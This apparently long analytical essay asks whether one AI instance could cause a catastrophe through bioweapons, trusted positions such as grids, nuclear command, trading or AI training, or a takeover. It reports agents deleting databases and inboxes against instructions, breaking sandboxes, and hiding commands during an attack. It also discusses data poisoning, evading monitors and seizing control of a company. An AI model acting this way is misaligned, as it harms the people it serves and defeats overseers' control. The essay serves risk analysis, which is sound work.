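Throughout 2026, Anthropic treated its strongest models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though with less confidence than before. In June, its *Claude Fable 5* summary called the finding on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 between the two levels. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 gives the fullest reasons. Outside biology experts gave that model a median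 score of 2 out of 4 for the help it offered, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has rated any of the company's models as equal to a world-leading specialist.

The model's weaknesses would hinder a lone instance even more than a team. According to Anthropic, it rarely has new ideas, has poor strategic judgement, presents guesses as figures, and makes mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. An instance working through a deceived novice would have nobody to catch its mistakes.

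A defensive exercise in the same document makes the gap between generalists and specialists look narrower. Teams of biologists and AI experts had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Specialists did slightly better on average, but the best team of generalists outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. However, all the teams included people with doctorates, and the teams only had to write a plan.

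*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, agrees that November's model doesn't reach CB-2 either. He quotes Anthropic's finding that no team's report on its main biology exercise has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But he complains that Anthropic hasn't explained what score would have crossed the threshold, and he doubts that its method will detect when a model crosses it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* notes that the September judgement relied heavily on exercises run by people. These are slow and use small panels, so one expert's opinion can shift the result. For example, one of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1 gave it zero, while the other two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist.

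Neither threshold measures whether a model would start such a project itself. Anthropic assesses that danger separately, and in September it raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It did so because of the models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, not because of anything in biology.

The two levels also roughly match different scales of catastrophe. Known diseases have a documented history, and some immunity or treatment usually exists, so an attack with one could easily cause mass casualties but would be less likely to kill a tenth of humanity. If a global catastrophe requires a new disease, then causing it takes an ability that Anthropic thinks its models still lack.

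More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report found that AI systems can lower the barriers to making biological weapons by producing laboratory instructions and troubleshooting experiments. It also found substantial uncertainty about how much this raises the real-world risk, because such weapons are difficult to make in practice. The report came out in February, before Mythos 5 and all later models.

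### Will automated laboratories remove the bottleneck?

An instance could avoid depending on people if it had a laboratory that ran itself. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes the closest thing so far, a system called AutoDNA that scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University presented in *Nature* in 2026. A user makes a request in ordinary language, and AutoDNA's AI agents plan the experiment and operate the instruments. Turner thinks such laboratories reduce the expertise a user needs, which could help both legitimate researchers and people with dangerous aims.

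However, people built and configured AutoDNA, prepared its chemicals, restocked its supplies, fixed some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no living cells or animals. An instance that took control of AutoDNA would still depend on the staff, who would have a good chance of noticing an experiment nobody had ordered. Turner also distinguishes running a laboratory safely from keeping dangerous work out of it.

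Better robots wouldn't help an AI decide what to do when an experiment fails. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave five leading agents the records of 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics and asked each to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. An experienced colleague could supply such a hint, but a lone instance would have to manage without one. The test is small and comes from a company that works on laboratory AI, so the exact scores deserve less weight than the agents' general weakness at choosing the next step.

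Learning from mistakes is also slower in biology. A software agent can rerun its program within seconds, but Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that each biological test is slow, costly and only partly informative. She describes the cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as still "often anecdotal" for AI systems. An instance that needed months of such cycles would have difficulty working unnoticed for that long, whatever equipment it controlled.

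The other way around the bottleneck is for an instance with money to pay a company to do part of the work. It would then face the supplier's own screening and identity checks, which held up Mythos 5 for most of the run in which it published its malicious package. The US government tightened the rules on ordering synthetic DNA in the autumn of 2026, and biosecurity experts gave the change "tempered praise", according to a *Science* headline in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

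Developers can also limit the instance's capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the public version of Anthropic's newest model blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the older Opus 5. Such a filter doesn't depend on whether the user or the instance had the bad idea, so it should hinder a deviant instance as well as a malicious user. However, approved organisations can apply for a version with looser limits on biology, and they are the most likely to connect it to laboratory equipment.

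Approval doesn't guarantee good intentions either. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (September 2026) reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. Misuse by trained scientists remains the more immediate danger because they already have the hands and laboratories that an instance lacks. An instance acting on its own would have to find such people or deceive them. For now, the physical work is a much stronger barrier to a lone instance than the planning. That barrier would weaken most if laboratories let agents order supplies and run experiments without a person approving each order and experiment.

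## Could one instance in a trusted position cause a catastrophe with a few decisions?

An instance trying to make a pathogen has to get past the people who approve laboratory orders, but some jobs already carry enough authority to do great harm without a large budget, helpers or a long plan. A grid operator can cut off a town with a few commands. Companies now give AI agents some such permissions, and the optimists' points about computing power and sustained effort matter little when one command does the damage. The danger then depends on how much harm a single decision can do and whether anyone else must approve it first.

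### Low stakes and high stakes

In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a low-stakes setting as one where no small number of decisions matters much. Only the average behaviour counts, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. An agent that handles a shop's refunds works in such a setting. If it starts to approve bad claims, the shop loses some money until the developer retrains the model on the new examples.

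Christiano makes this precise with three quantities. ρ is the most that one decision can cost compared with the alternatives, k is the number of decisions the AI makes before developers can retrain it on the latest data, and T is the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-aligned AI, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

Suppose a bad refund costs $50, retraining takes 100 decisions to catch up, and the constant is 1. After a million decisions, the limit on total losses is $5 million, or $5 per decision. After 100 million, it is $50 million, or 50 cents per decision. The limit on the average loss keeps falling, so good average behaviour is enough. But if one decision could cost $1 billion, the limit after a million decisions would be $100 trillion, which is roughly the world's annual output and too high to be a useful guarantee.

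Testers who measure only how often an agent makes mistakes also miss the danger, because the error rate leaves out how much each mistake costs. An agent that gets one decision in a million wrong looks 10,000 times as reliable as one that gets 1% wrong. But if each mistake costs $1 billion for the first agent and $50 for the second, the first loses an average of $1,000 per decision and the second loses 50 cents.

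Low stakes don't guarantee safety. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that every big change takes thousands of small steps, and argues that things could still go badly wrong if people couldn't understand the steps. *Low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of personal notes on his idea, treats the high-stakes problem as a different kind of problem, not just a harder one, because it concerns only whether any single action ever causes something terrible. The notes assume a resource-intensive detector that can recognise such an action, for example a person working with a trusted AI and plenty of time. During training, developers can let the AI fail on invented situations where the detector can catch it, but they must prevent every failure in the real world.

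### What lone insiders have done

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit while the aircraft was cruising at 38,000 feet. According to the French air-accident investigators, BEA (2016), the autopilot's target altitude was changed to 100 feet, the lowest possible setting, 26 seconds after the door closed behind him, and the change took one second. The aircraft hit a mountain about ten minutes later, killing all 150 people on board, three times the number of deaths in California's law.

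The co-pilot needed very little beyond his seat to crash the plane. BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A320-211, registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings* reports that he had practised the autopilot settings while alone on the previous flight. On the crash flight, the reinforced door meant to stop hijackers kept the captain out. The report adds that several doctors had treated the co-pilot in the preceding months, and that one had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. None of them told the aviation authorities, so the warning signs didn't reach anyone with the power to ground him.

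The anthrax letters of 2001 took far more skill and killed fewer people. They caused five deaths and 17 illnesses. Even if every illness counted as a serious injury, the total of 22 would be less than half the number in California's law. When the US Justice Department closed the case in 2010, it said that Bruce Ivins, a government scientist, had "acted alone". No court tested that finding. Ivins denied involvement and died in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to indict him, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.

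If the finding is right, his job gave him both the material and the expertise. A task force of 25 to 30 full-time investigators, who at first pursued another scientist, took more than eight years to finish the investigation. An insider's misconduct can be obvious while the insider stays unidentified and in the job, which weakens the optimists' argument that failed attempts will serve as warnings.

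Armed forces with nuclear weapons have planned for lone insiders for decades. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people at any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific rule makes an exception. Both must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. *Two-man rule* (The President and the Bomb) describes how missile silos enforce this physically, by placing the two launch keys too far apart for one person to turn both. The manual states that such measures "do not provide absolute assurance", and it layers them so that safety does not depend on any single one.

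A two-person rule can easily fail to require that the second person understand the task. Days after the Germanwings crash, Europe's aviation regulator recommended that airlines always keep two people in the cockpit. The second person could be a flight attendant, who might not recognise a change to the autopilot. German airlines dropped the practice in 2017, arguing that it had not made flying safer.

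### Accidents by agents with access

AI agents have already done damage with permissions they got without anyone breaking into a system. In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the main database and backups of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* (2026) gives the founder's account. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, hit a mismatched credential during a routine task. It found an access token stored elsewhere and used it to send a deletion command, and no step required confirmation. The agent later wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying", though a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

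The deleted database was hosted by Railway, a hosting company. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the deletion request carried valid credentials, so the system treated it like any other. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports a disruption of more than 30 hours. Railway then restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

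That recovery was not guaranteed. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion sent by a program took effect immediately. In the Railway support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee told another customer, who had lost data on 13 April, that such a deletion was permanent. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both kinds of deletion.

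An AI agent at Meta caused harm by giving wrong advice. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* reports that an engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted an answer on the company forum without the engineer's permission. An employee followed the wrong answer, and for about two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data that they had no right to see. Meta rated the incident at its second-highest severity level but said that nobody had mishandled user data. The company could close the access, but that would not undo anything people had already read. The agent also needed a person to act on its advice, and that person could have checked it first.

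Neither accident came near $1 billion. In *ANCHOR*, Song and Qi (2026) tried to rate the worst that agents could do. They had an AI play a persistent criminal against eight models, with tasks drawn from US court records. All eight models eventually complied, and their combined harm and risk scores ranged from 65.3 to 82.8 out of 100. Each score averages two ratings, one for how much the agent helped and one for how large a harm its output could make possible. When Song and Qi placed Claude Haiku 4.5 in an environment with realistic company files and applications, its rating for possible harm rose from 65.7 to 83.7, which fits the idea that an agent's position matters.

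But these numbers are weak evidence of actual damage. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did all the scoring, and it wrongly marked two runs that had produced harmful material as refusals. A language model also simulated the results of the agents' actions, so no real bank clerk or supplier could refuse a request. The score for a planned billion-dollar fraud mostly reflects the plan's ambition. The tests also had a determined criminal giving the orders, so they measure misuse more than deviance.

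### Four positions

A better way to judge the danger is to look at particular jobs and count the people who would have to agree before a disaster could happen.

| Position | What one decision can do | Approvals needed for a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Grid control room | Cut power to a city or region | Possibly none for a mass-casualty disaster; several control rooms for a global one |
| Nuclear launch crew | Nothing without a valid order | The president's order and at least two crew members |
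| Adviser to a president | Sway one person | One |
| Automated trading | Lose hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour | None, inside limits set beforehand |
| Training the next AI model | Alter every copy of that model | As many as the developer requires |

Simple automation has run parts of power grids for decades. A protective relay, for example, disconnects a faulty line in a fraction of a second without human approval. Grid operators have adopted newer AI tools mainly for planning and paperwork. PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, announced in 2025 that it would use Google's AI to speed up applications to connect new power plants, a role that gives an agent no control over grid equipment.

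With a control-room operator's permissions, an instance could do much more. In December 2015, hackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian power distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers, but crews restored the supply by hand within hours. The blackout of August 2003, which hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, lasted longer. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that it caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone, so one regional blackout can exceed the 50-death threshold in California's law.

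Grid operators plan for the loss of any single large line or power station, and the 2003 blackout took a chain of failures, including an alarm system that stopped working. But that planning doesn't protect against one operator who disconnects ten lines. An operator in a single control room still couldn't cause a global catastrophe, because different organisations run the grids of different countries, and crews can reconnect lines that somebody has only switched off.

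Nuclear weapons require the most approvals at the lowest levels of command and the fewest at the top. The Pentagon's manual requires two certified people, so an AI agent could not be one of them, and the US government's 2022 review of nuclear policy promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. An instance that controlled some equipment at a missile base could not launch anything on its own authority.

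The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* explains that the US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, past reforms aimed to stop rogue commanders, and service members must carry out every legal order to launch. They check that the order is genuine but do not decide whether it is wise. An AI instance that gave the president a false warning or bad advice would therefore need to convince only one person.

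Ordinary software in a trusted position has nearly caused a catastrophe. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. The United States compares satellite warnings with ground radar, which makes it much harder for one faulty system to start a war, but this protection weakens if the same AI interprets both.

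Financial firms let software act without approval because trading is too fast for people. In 2012 a technician at the American trading firm Knight Capital failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and no second technician checked the installation. The firm's software then sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Language-model agents have so far had less authority. In 2025, for example, Visa and Mastercard introduced systems that let AI agents pay for purchases within limits the customer sets.

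Extra approvals don't always catch a mistake. In August 2020, three people at Citibank approved a payment that sent almost $900 million of the bank's own money to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Two years later, an appeals court ruled that the lenders had to return what they had kept. In principle, most financial errors can be reversed like this, because they move money between owners without destroying anything. Many would not count as property damage under the statutes either. Deleting a large bank's records and backups would be worse, since nobody would know who owned what.

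In 2026, AI agents hold the most authority when they work on training the next AI model. Anthropic said in September that Claude led about a quarter of the work of building its next models. An agent that prepares training data or edits training code could change how every copy of the next model behaves.

Such a change can be small. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The number needed hardly varied with the size of the model or its training data. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is much simpler than pursuing a hidden aim, so the result doesn't show that a few hundred documents could create a schemer.

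A corrupted model would also take months to do harm, which gives the developer time to find the problem in tests. But Christiano's remedy for a badly behaved AI in a low-stakes setting is to retrain it, and an AI in this position could undermine that remedy more directly than an AI in any other, by corrupting the retraining. The eventual disaster would involve many instances of the new model, which counts as recruitment under the definitions used here, although Carlsmith would probably trace it back to the one AI that made the change.

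### Will institutions hand over the authority?

Optimists can answer that nobody will carelessly give an AI such power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, often decades after its invention, and that regulators demand more evidence as those consequences grow. Companies that can't control their AI also lose money and customers. They recommend protections that engineers already use elsewhere, such as automatic cut-offs and giving each program only the permissions it needs.

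The total risk depends heavily on how quickly people delegate trusted positions to AI. Suppose that 10,000 instances held positions like the co-pilot's, and that each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of misusing its position to kill more than 50 people. The chance of at least one such event in a year would be about 1%, rising to about 63% with a million such positions.

For nuclear weapons, airliners and grid control rooms, the record supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Their argument fits ordinary software much less well, because a company can give an agent dangerous authority without ever deciding to. Nobody at PocketOS chose to let the agent delete the database, but somebody had left a token with unlimited permissions where the agent could find it. Agents also don't always wait for approval. Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, said that her agent deleted her entire inbox even though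 she had told it to confirm with her before taking any action. An agent can ignore an instruction to ask first, so a system that blocks the command until a second person approves it gives much better protection.

People can also drop the approval step because they find it tedious. In 2016 Google's AI recommended settings for cooling the company's data centres, and staff applied them. By 2018 the AI controlled the cooling directly, partly because staff had found that applying its recommendations took too much effort. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call this a well-managed handover, since Google had two years of evidence, limited what the AI could do and let staff take back control at any time. But almost any organisation whose staff act on an AI's recommendations has the same reason to drop approval.

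AI companies have too few people to approve every action their AIs take. If a person spent ten seconds on each of the roughly one billion agent decisions that Anthropic's monitoring screened in August, the company would need more than 16,000 full-time reviewers, more than Epoch AI's estimate of the combined staff of the leading AI companies. So developers have to choose a small number of decisions for people to approve and leave the rest to automatic filters or other AIs.

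A second AI is a weaker safeguard than a second person if it shares the first AI's flaws. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves a disastrous action one time in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, both approve it one time in a million. If the second repeats the first's mistakes half the time, both approve it one time in 2,000.

Railway's 48-hour delay is a cheaper protection that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement at the moment of the decision. It lets customers reverse deletions that would otherwise be permanent, which in Christiano's terms lowers ρ. Banks could hold unusual payments in the same way, and AI developers could keep old versions of their training data and code. Some decisions can't be delayed. A relay has a fraction of a second to disconnect a faulty line, and a president would have minutes to respond to a missile warning.

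## Could one instance take control away from humanity?

An instance in a trusted position could black out a region or wipe a bank's records, but people would repair the damage and switch the instance off. To cause the highest tier of catastrophe, an AI would have to gain power over humanity and keep it permanently, despite everyone trying to take it back. Some of the best-known writing on AI risk argues that a single AI could do this, while other writers think it would take many.

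### A decisive strategic advantage

The argument that one AI could take control comes mainly from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the definition Carlsmith quotes, an AI has a *decisive strategic advantage* if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom imagined a system far better than people at the skills that bring power. Karnofsky's Cold Takes post lists several, including hacking, manipulating people, making money, inventing weapons that are cheap to build, and designing better AI. An AI that can design better AI can use that skill to improve its other skills. If the improvement took only days or weeks, the first system might be unbeatable before a second one began.

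An AI with such an advantage would need very little motive. The inequality for joining a plot, q × G − (1 − q) × L − I > H, also applies to starting one. If the AI is almost certain to win, the chance of success q is close to 1, so the expected loss from failure, (1 − q) × L, is close to zero. If it can win in many different ways, it can choose one it doesn't object to, so its dislike of the steps, I, is also close to zero. The inequality then reduces to G > H, meaning that the AI values success more than honest behaviour. This is true of any AI that sees even a slight benefit in running the world.

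Carlsmith points out that the argument is much harder to make without the assumed advantage, because all five quantities then matter. He thinks writers on AI risk have often skipped this step, including him in an earlier report. He also doubts that an AI could always find a way around its scruples, because a developer that had really taught it not to lie, hack or manipulate people would have closed off most routes to power.

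*The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, uses AlphaGo Zero to explain why an AI would get so far ahead. In three days, this program went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing far better than any person, without seeing any human games. The essay adds that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire.

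The Go example shows that AI can exceed human ability, but it is weak evidence about the speed of a takeover. AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games against itself in those three days, on a board that a computer can simulate perfectly. No AI can practise against real governments and armies five million times. The hardware comparison also overstates the advantage of current systems. By Epoch AI's generous conversion, an instance writing without a break does 36 days of human thinking in a day, so it is tens of times as fast as a person, not millions.

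Carlsmith gives other reasons for doubt. Slightly weaker AIs will already exist when the first superintelligent AI arrives, and their work will have changed how easily anything can take over. Some of them will have worked at the company that built it, where they may have strengthened computer security, looked for holes in monitoring and helped to watch the new system. Rival companies' AIs will be improving quickly too. He is also unsure how much of an advantage superintelligence gives over a large number of fast AIs that are only somewhat better than people. But he finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have a decisive advantage if capabilities rose extremely quickly.

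Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, applies similar reasoning to *AI 2027*, a forecast in whose darker ending AIs kill everyone with biological weapons. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he lists defences that equally advanced technology could bring, such as tiny air filters inside the nose and lungs, or an automatic process that turns the discovery of a pathogen into instructions for adjusting people's immune systems. He calls part of the list full science fiction. His reasoning is sound, because anyone who assumes attackers will have the technology of the 2030s should assume defenders will have it too. But a defence works only after people install it, and many websites were still exposed after the PHP fix came out in October 2026.

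AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, thinks such calculations will not matter for long. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of improving itself, ending with models capable enough to make every argument about what AI can't do "moot". This could be right about the gap between AI and people. It doesn't follow that one deviant instance would be ahead of the others, because a company that trains a better model will normally run thousands of equally capable copies of it.

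### Attack time, defence time and head start

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of when one AI can defeat the rest. Let A be the time that the first powerful AI needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables a rival. D is the time the rival needs to prepare a defence, and L is how far its development lags behind. The first AI wins alone if

A < L + D

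Even if attack and defence take equally long, the AI with the head start wins. In one of the paper's examples, taking the time unit as a day, the head start averages 60 days, the attack 6 and the defence 3, and a single winner is almost certain. In another, the head start averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence 3, and the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%.

They think an attack is fairly likely to take less time than a defence, and also fairly likely to take less time than the lag. Either would be enough to produce a single winner. Their evidence about defence comes from cybersecurity, where an attacker and a defender who each have time to find one flaw in a system will probably find different ones, so the attack will succeed. A defender with the resources to find nearly all the flaws does much better, so heavy investment may reverse the advantage.

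The model compares AIs that different teams develop at different times. A lone instance of a widely used model has millions of equally capable copies, so it has no developmental lead over them. However, the copies don't start defending until somebody notices a problem and sets them to work on it. The lead, L, is therefore the time that the instance goes unnoticed.

If people noticed a deviant instance after ten days, the median that Air and colleagues cite for intrusions, and took two more days to respond, the instance would have 12 days to act. A worm can do its damage in a few hours, but nobody has described a credible way for a current model to gain permanent control over eight billion people in 12 days. An instance that stayed hidden for a year would have far more time, so hiding would probably help it more than attacking faster.

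### The players who thought they had lost

Krueger's war game followed the *AI 2027* scenario and took place in Washington, with players including well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. The AI went rogue so openly that nobody could miss it. The players shut AI down internationally by unplugging all the servers, but they took a few months to lock everything down. By then the AI was hiding on a few computers, and most of the players concluded that they had lost.

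The game stopped there, so the loss was a judgement about what would have happened next, and that judgement depended heavily on the scenario's premise. If players assume that the AI can think of plans they can't, they will expect it to win from almost any position, whether it has three computers or three million. The economist Thomas Schelling remarked that nobody, however imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. The AI might therefore have had a winning plan that the players couldn't name, but their belief in such a plan doesn't show that one existed.

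War games give better evidence about how people make decisions. These players took months over the shutdown, despite an unmistakable warning, and Krueger blames the loss partly on their decision to switch off every other AI. Both mistakes seem realistic, but a single game can't show how often officials would make them, or whether a hidden AI would have survived without them.

### Could well-behaved AIs contain a rogue one?

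*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives a reason to expect the well-behaved AIs to win. It borrows from game theory, where the second player in some board games can't have a guaranteed way to win because the first player could copy it. Similarly, Christiano supposes that whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain influence over the long-term future, people with aligned AIs and similar resources can do too. A rogue AI that starts with 1% of the world's resources should then end up with about 1% of the influence. A lone instance would start with much less. If it had one 2.2-millionth of one company's output, as in the earlier estimate for GPT-5, it would end up with a negligible share.

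He calls this an assumption because it can fail. Here are some of the ways:

- *The rogue AI may be willing to destroy what the defenders want to protect.* A defending AI can't profitably copy an attack with a deadly pathogen, because the people it works for would die. Krueger recounts Christiano's suggestion that an aligned AI could, at worst, store people's minds on computers until the conflict was over. Krueger thinks this sounds dodgy, and the technology doesn't exist.
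- *People may not let the defending AI use the best strategy.* A critic objected that an AI that defers to its user's wishes will also defer to the user's mistakes, and can't copy a plan that the user doesn't understand. Christiano replied that the user doesn't have to choose a plan. The user can ask the AI to gain flexible influence for later use. That answer works only if the user can trust the AI with a great deal of power.
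- *People may give resources to the wrong AIs.* Christiano himself worried that some would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

The law may also slow the defenders. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* points out that an AI acting for a company or a person must obey the law, while a rogue one need not. If the rogue were hiding on a hospital's server, for example, the defending AI couldn't legally break in and delete it without permission. Courts can grant permission, but this can take time. On 2 March 2021, Microsoft disclosed that hackers were attacking servers running its email software. Six weeks later, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a court's approval, had removed the hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned computers.

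Defenders also can't count on a weak AI to wait until it is strong. The same essay argues that an AI weaker than humanity might accept very poor odds if it expected its developer to shut it down or delete it, since it would lose nothing by failing. It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making a similar point about a model that knows its developer will replace it within months. So a lone instance might try to seize control long before it had a realistic chance of success. The attempt would probably fail, but it could still kill many people.

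The larger worry is that staying safe could itself require giving AIs control. In *Michael Thiessen's Shortform*, Thiessen considers an AI whose job is to protect his home. It can't wait for an attack, because another AI might cut off the power or destroy its chips with a laser. He argues that to be sure of protecting one house, it would have to monitor and control a hugely disproportionate share of the world, and perhaps all of it. Krueger describes a related problem in war. If people allow their AIs only simple, predictable orders, a faster opponent may beat them, but if they hand the whole war effort to AIs, they have given up the control they were fighting for.

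Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still prefer a world with many powerful AIs. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. A world with one dominant AI then has a 90% chance of going badly. In a world with thousands, about a tenth would act as humanity's advocates, and humans might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do. They concede that constant conflict among the AIs could make people civilian casualties. The argument also depends on the AIs' values being independent. Copies of a single model would mostly be aligned or misaligned together, so having thousands of them would be little safer than having one.

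How much power people must give up to defend against a rogue instance depends on how capable it is. If it is no more capable than the models defenders already use, they can cancel its credentials, fix the flaws it relies on and stop its run without putting an AI in charge of an army. The problem Thiessen and Krueger describe arises when the rogue is so much more capable that people can't understand the defence against it.

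### Arguments that need many AIs

Karnofsky asks whether AIs only about as capable as skilled people would win if they coordinated against humanity. His numbers come from a report by Cotra. Training the first such system might take 10^30 calculations, and running one copy might take 10^14 a second. The computers used for training could therefore supply 10^16 seconds of running time, enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

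Those copies could then earn money, rent more computers and look for cheaper ways to run themselves. By comparison, Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's output in 2025 is equivalent to about 2.2 million instances working non-stop, so Karnofsky's population is more than 100 times as large.

His AIs would still have to stop people from switching them off. He thinks they would need a headquarters, meaning property where they could run servers and build equipment in safety. They might get it through human allies who rent buildings for them, or by faking signs of useful work while they used a company's own data centre. He argues that a balance of power among many companies' AIs wouldn't protect people if the AIs would all rather side with each other than with people. The argument is strong if one grants its premise that the AIs consistently want to overthrow humanity and are willing to work together,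 but he sets aside why they would.

Karnofsky does have a scenario for a single AI, in which people run very few human-level AIs and leave most of the world's computers free to run more. One AI could then break into enough servers to make some copies of itself, recruit a few people and start renting more servers. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase for this situation, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Ordinary security and competition for servers would stop such an AI much more easily in a world already full of working AIs. So caution about using AI could make a lone instance more dangerous, as Krueger's war game also suggests.

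*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) assumes a world where AIs already write most code, run factories and investment firms, and would fight any war. Christiano says one misbehaving AI is not generally a problem in that world, because others would oppose it or alert people. The danger is that the AIs might all misbehave together, since each one's choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

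In the earlier inequality, suppose each AI values success at 10, failure at -5 and honest work at 1. Scruples aside, an AI does better by joining a takeover only if the chance of success is above 40%. If that chance equals the share of AIs that join, an AI that expects fewer than 40% to join will stay loyal, and one that expects more will join too. The AIs can therefore settle into all staying loyal or all joining. A lone instance would have almost no chance of success.

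Christiano thinks that a war could shift the AIs from one outcome to the other, because people would be less able to notice and fix problems. A few AIs might also start misbehaving, which would make the situation look less stable and persuade more to join. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small change can stop this kind of cascade. He imagined 100 people in a square, where one will riot whatever happens, another will riot if one person already has, another if two have, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. But if the person who would join after one rioter needs to see two instead, only one person riots. Similarly, a lone instance could start a takeover by others, but whether it does depends on how readily they would join.

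Christiano also says he doesn't know whether punishing an AI for every small offence that developers catch would teach it to behave or to attempt only offences too large for anyone to correct. He described his conclusions as speculative, with chances in the tens of percent, and expected clear experimental evidence in advance if the problem was real. In 2023 he also thought people would probably be fine even if every deep-learning system then in use turned against them at once.

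### A swarm inside an AI company

Cotra's account is newer and draws on a real event. After helping to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, she wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted in Platformer). She was describing how far the attack had moved towards takeover from earlier cases of AI cheating, in which single agents edited a test or read an answer file, rather than estimating the probability of takeover.

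In the rest of her scenario, a group of agents could be able to run secretly inside an AI company within about six months. They then weaken the systems meant to detect them. The company keeps supplying computing power and training better models, which the agents recruit. As staff delegate more work, the group gradually gains control of the company and the design of its future AIs. If governments and armed forces also depend on those AIs by then, the group can seize power by force.

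The July attack is better evidence for the beginning of this story than for the end. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that some of the agents later turned their attention to OpenAI. Cotra says about 7% of the transcripts contained a command disguised as a different one, though these seemed to be small tests. She thinks the agents could easily have hidden more from human investigators if they had tried, but nobody has tested that.

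Some readers of Cotra's essay asked how the agents would seize power, since superhuman weapons, a robot army or an independent industrial base are unlikely to exist within six months. Cotra clarified that her six months applied only to the secret group inside the company. Another reader asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on machines with no outside connections. That would have prevented this attack, but it wouldn't work for agents whose job is to help build the next model, because they need access to the company's systems.

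A third objection, and the most serious, is that the agents were trying too hard to finish a task, and hid information and cooperated only because it helped them do so. An agent that only wants to pass a test has no use for the company once the test is over, but Cotra's scenario needs agents with longer-term and more ambitious aims. She thinks another jump of the same size, in ambition as well as in cooperation and deception, could produce them.

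One instance could start such a group, as one agent started the main message board in July. But the attack didn't depend on that agent, since the agents in the test had already set up another board about five hours earlier. Every step after the first in Cotra's story also requires a swarm.

### RAND's study of extinction

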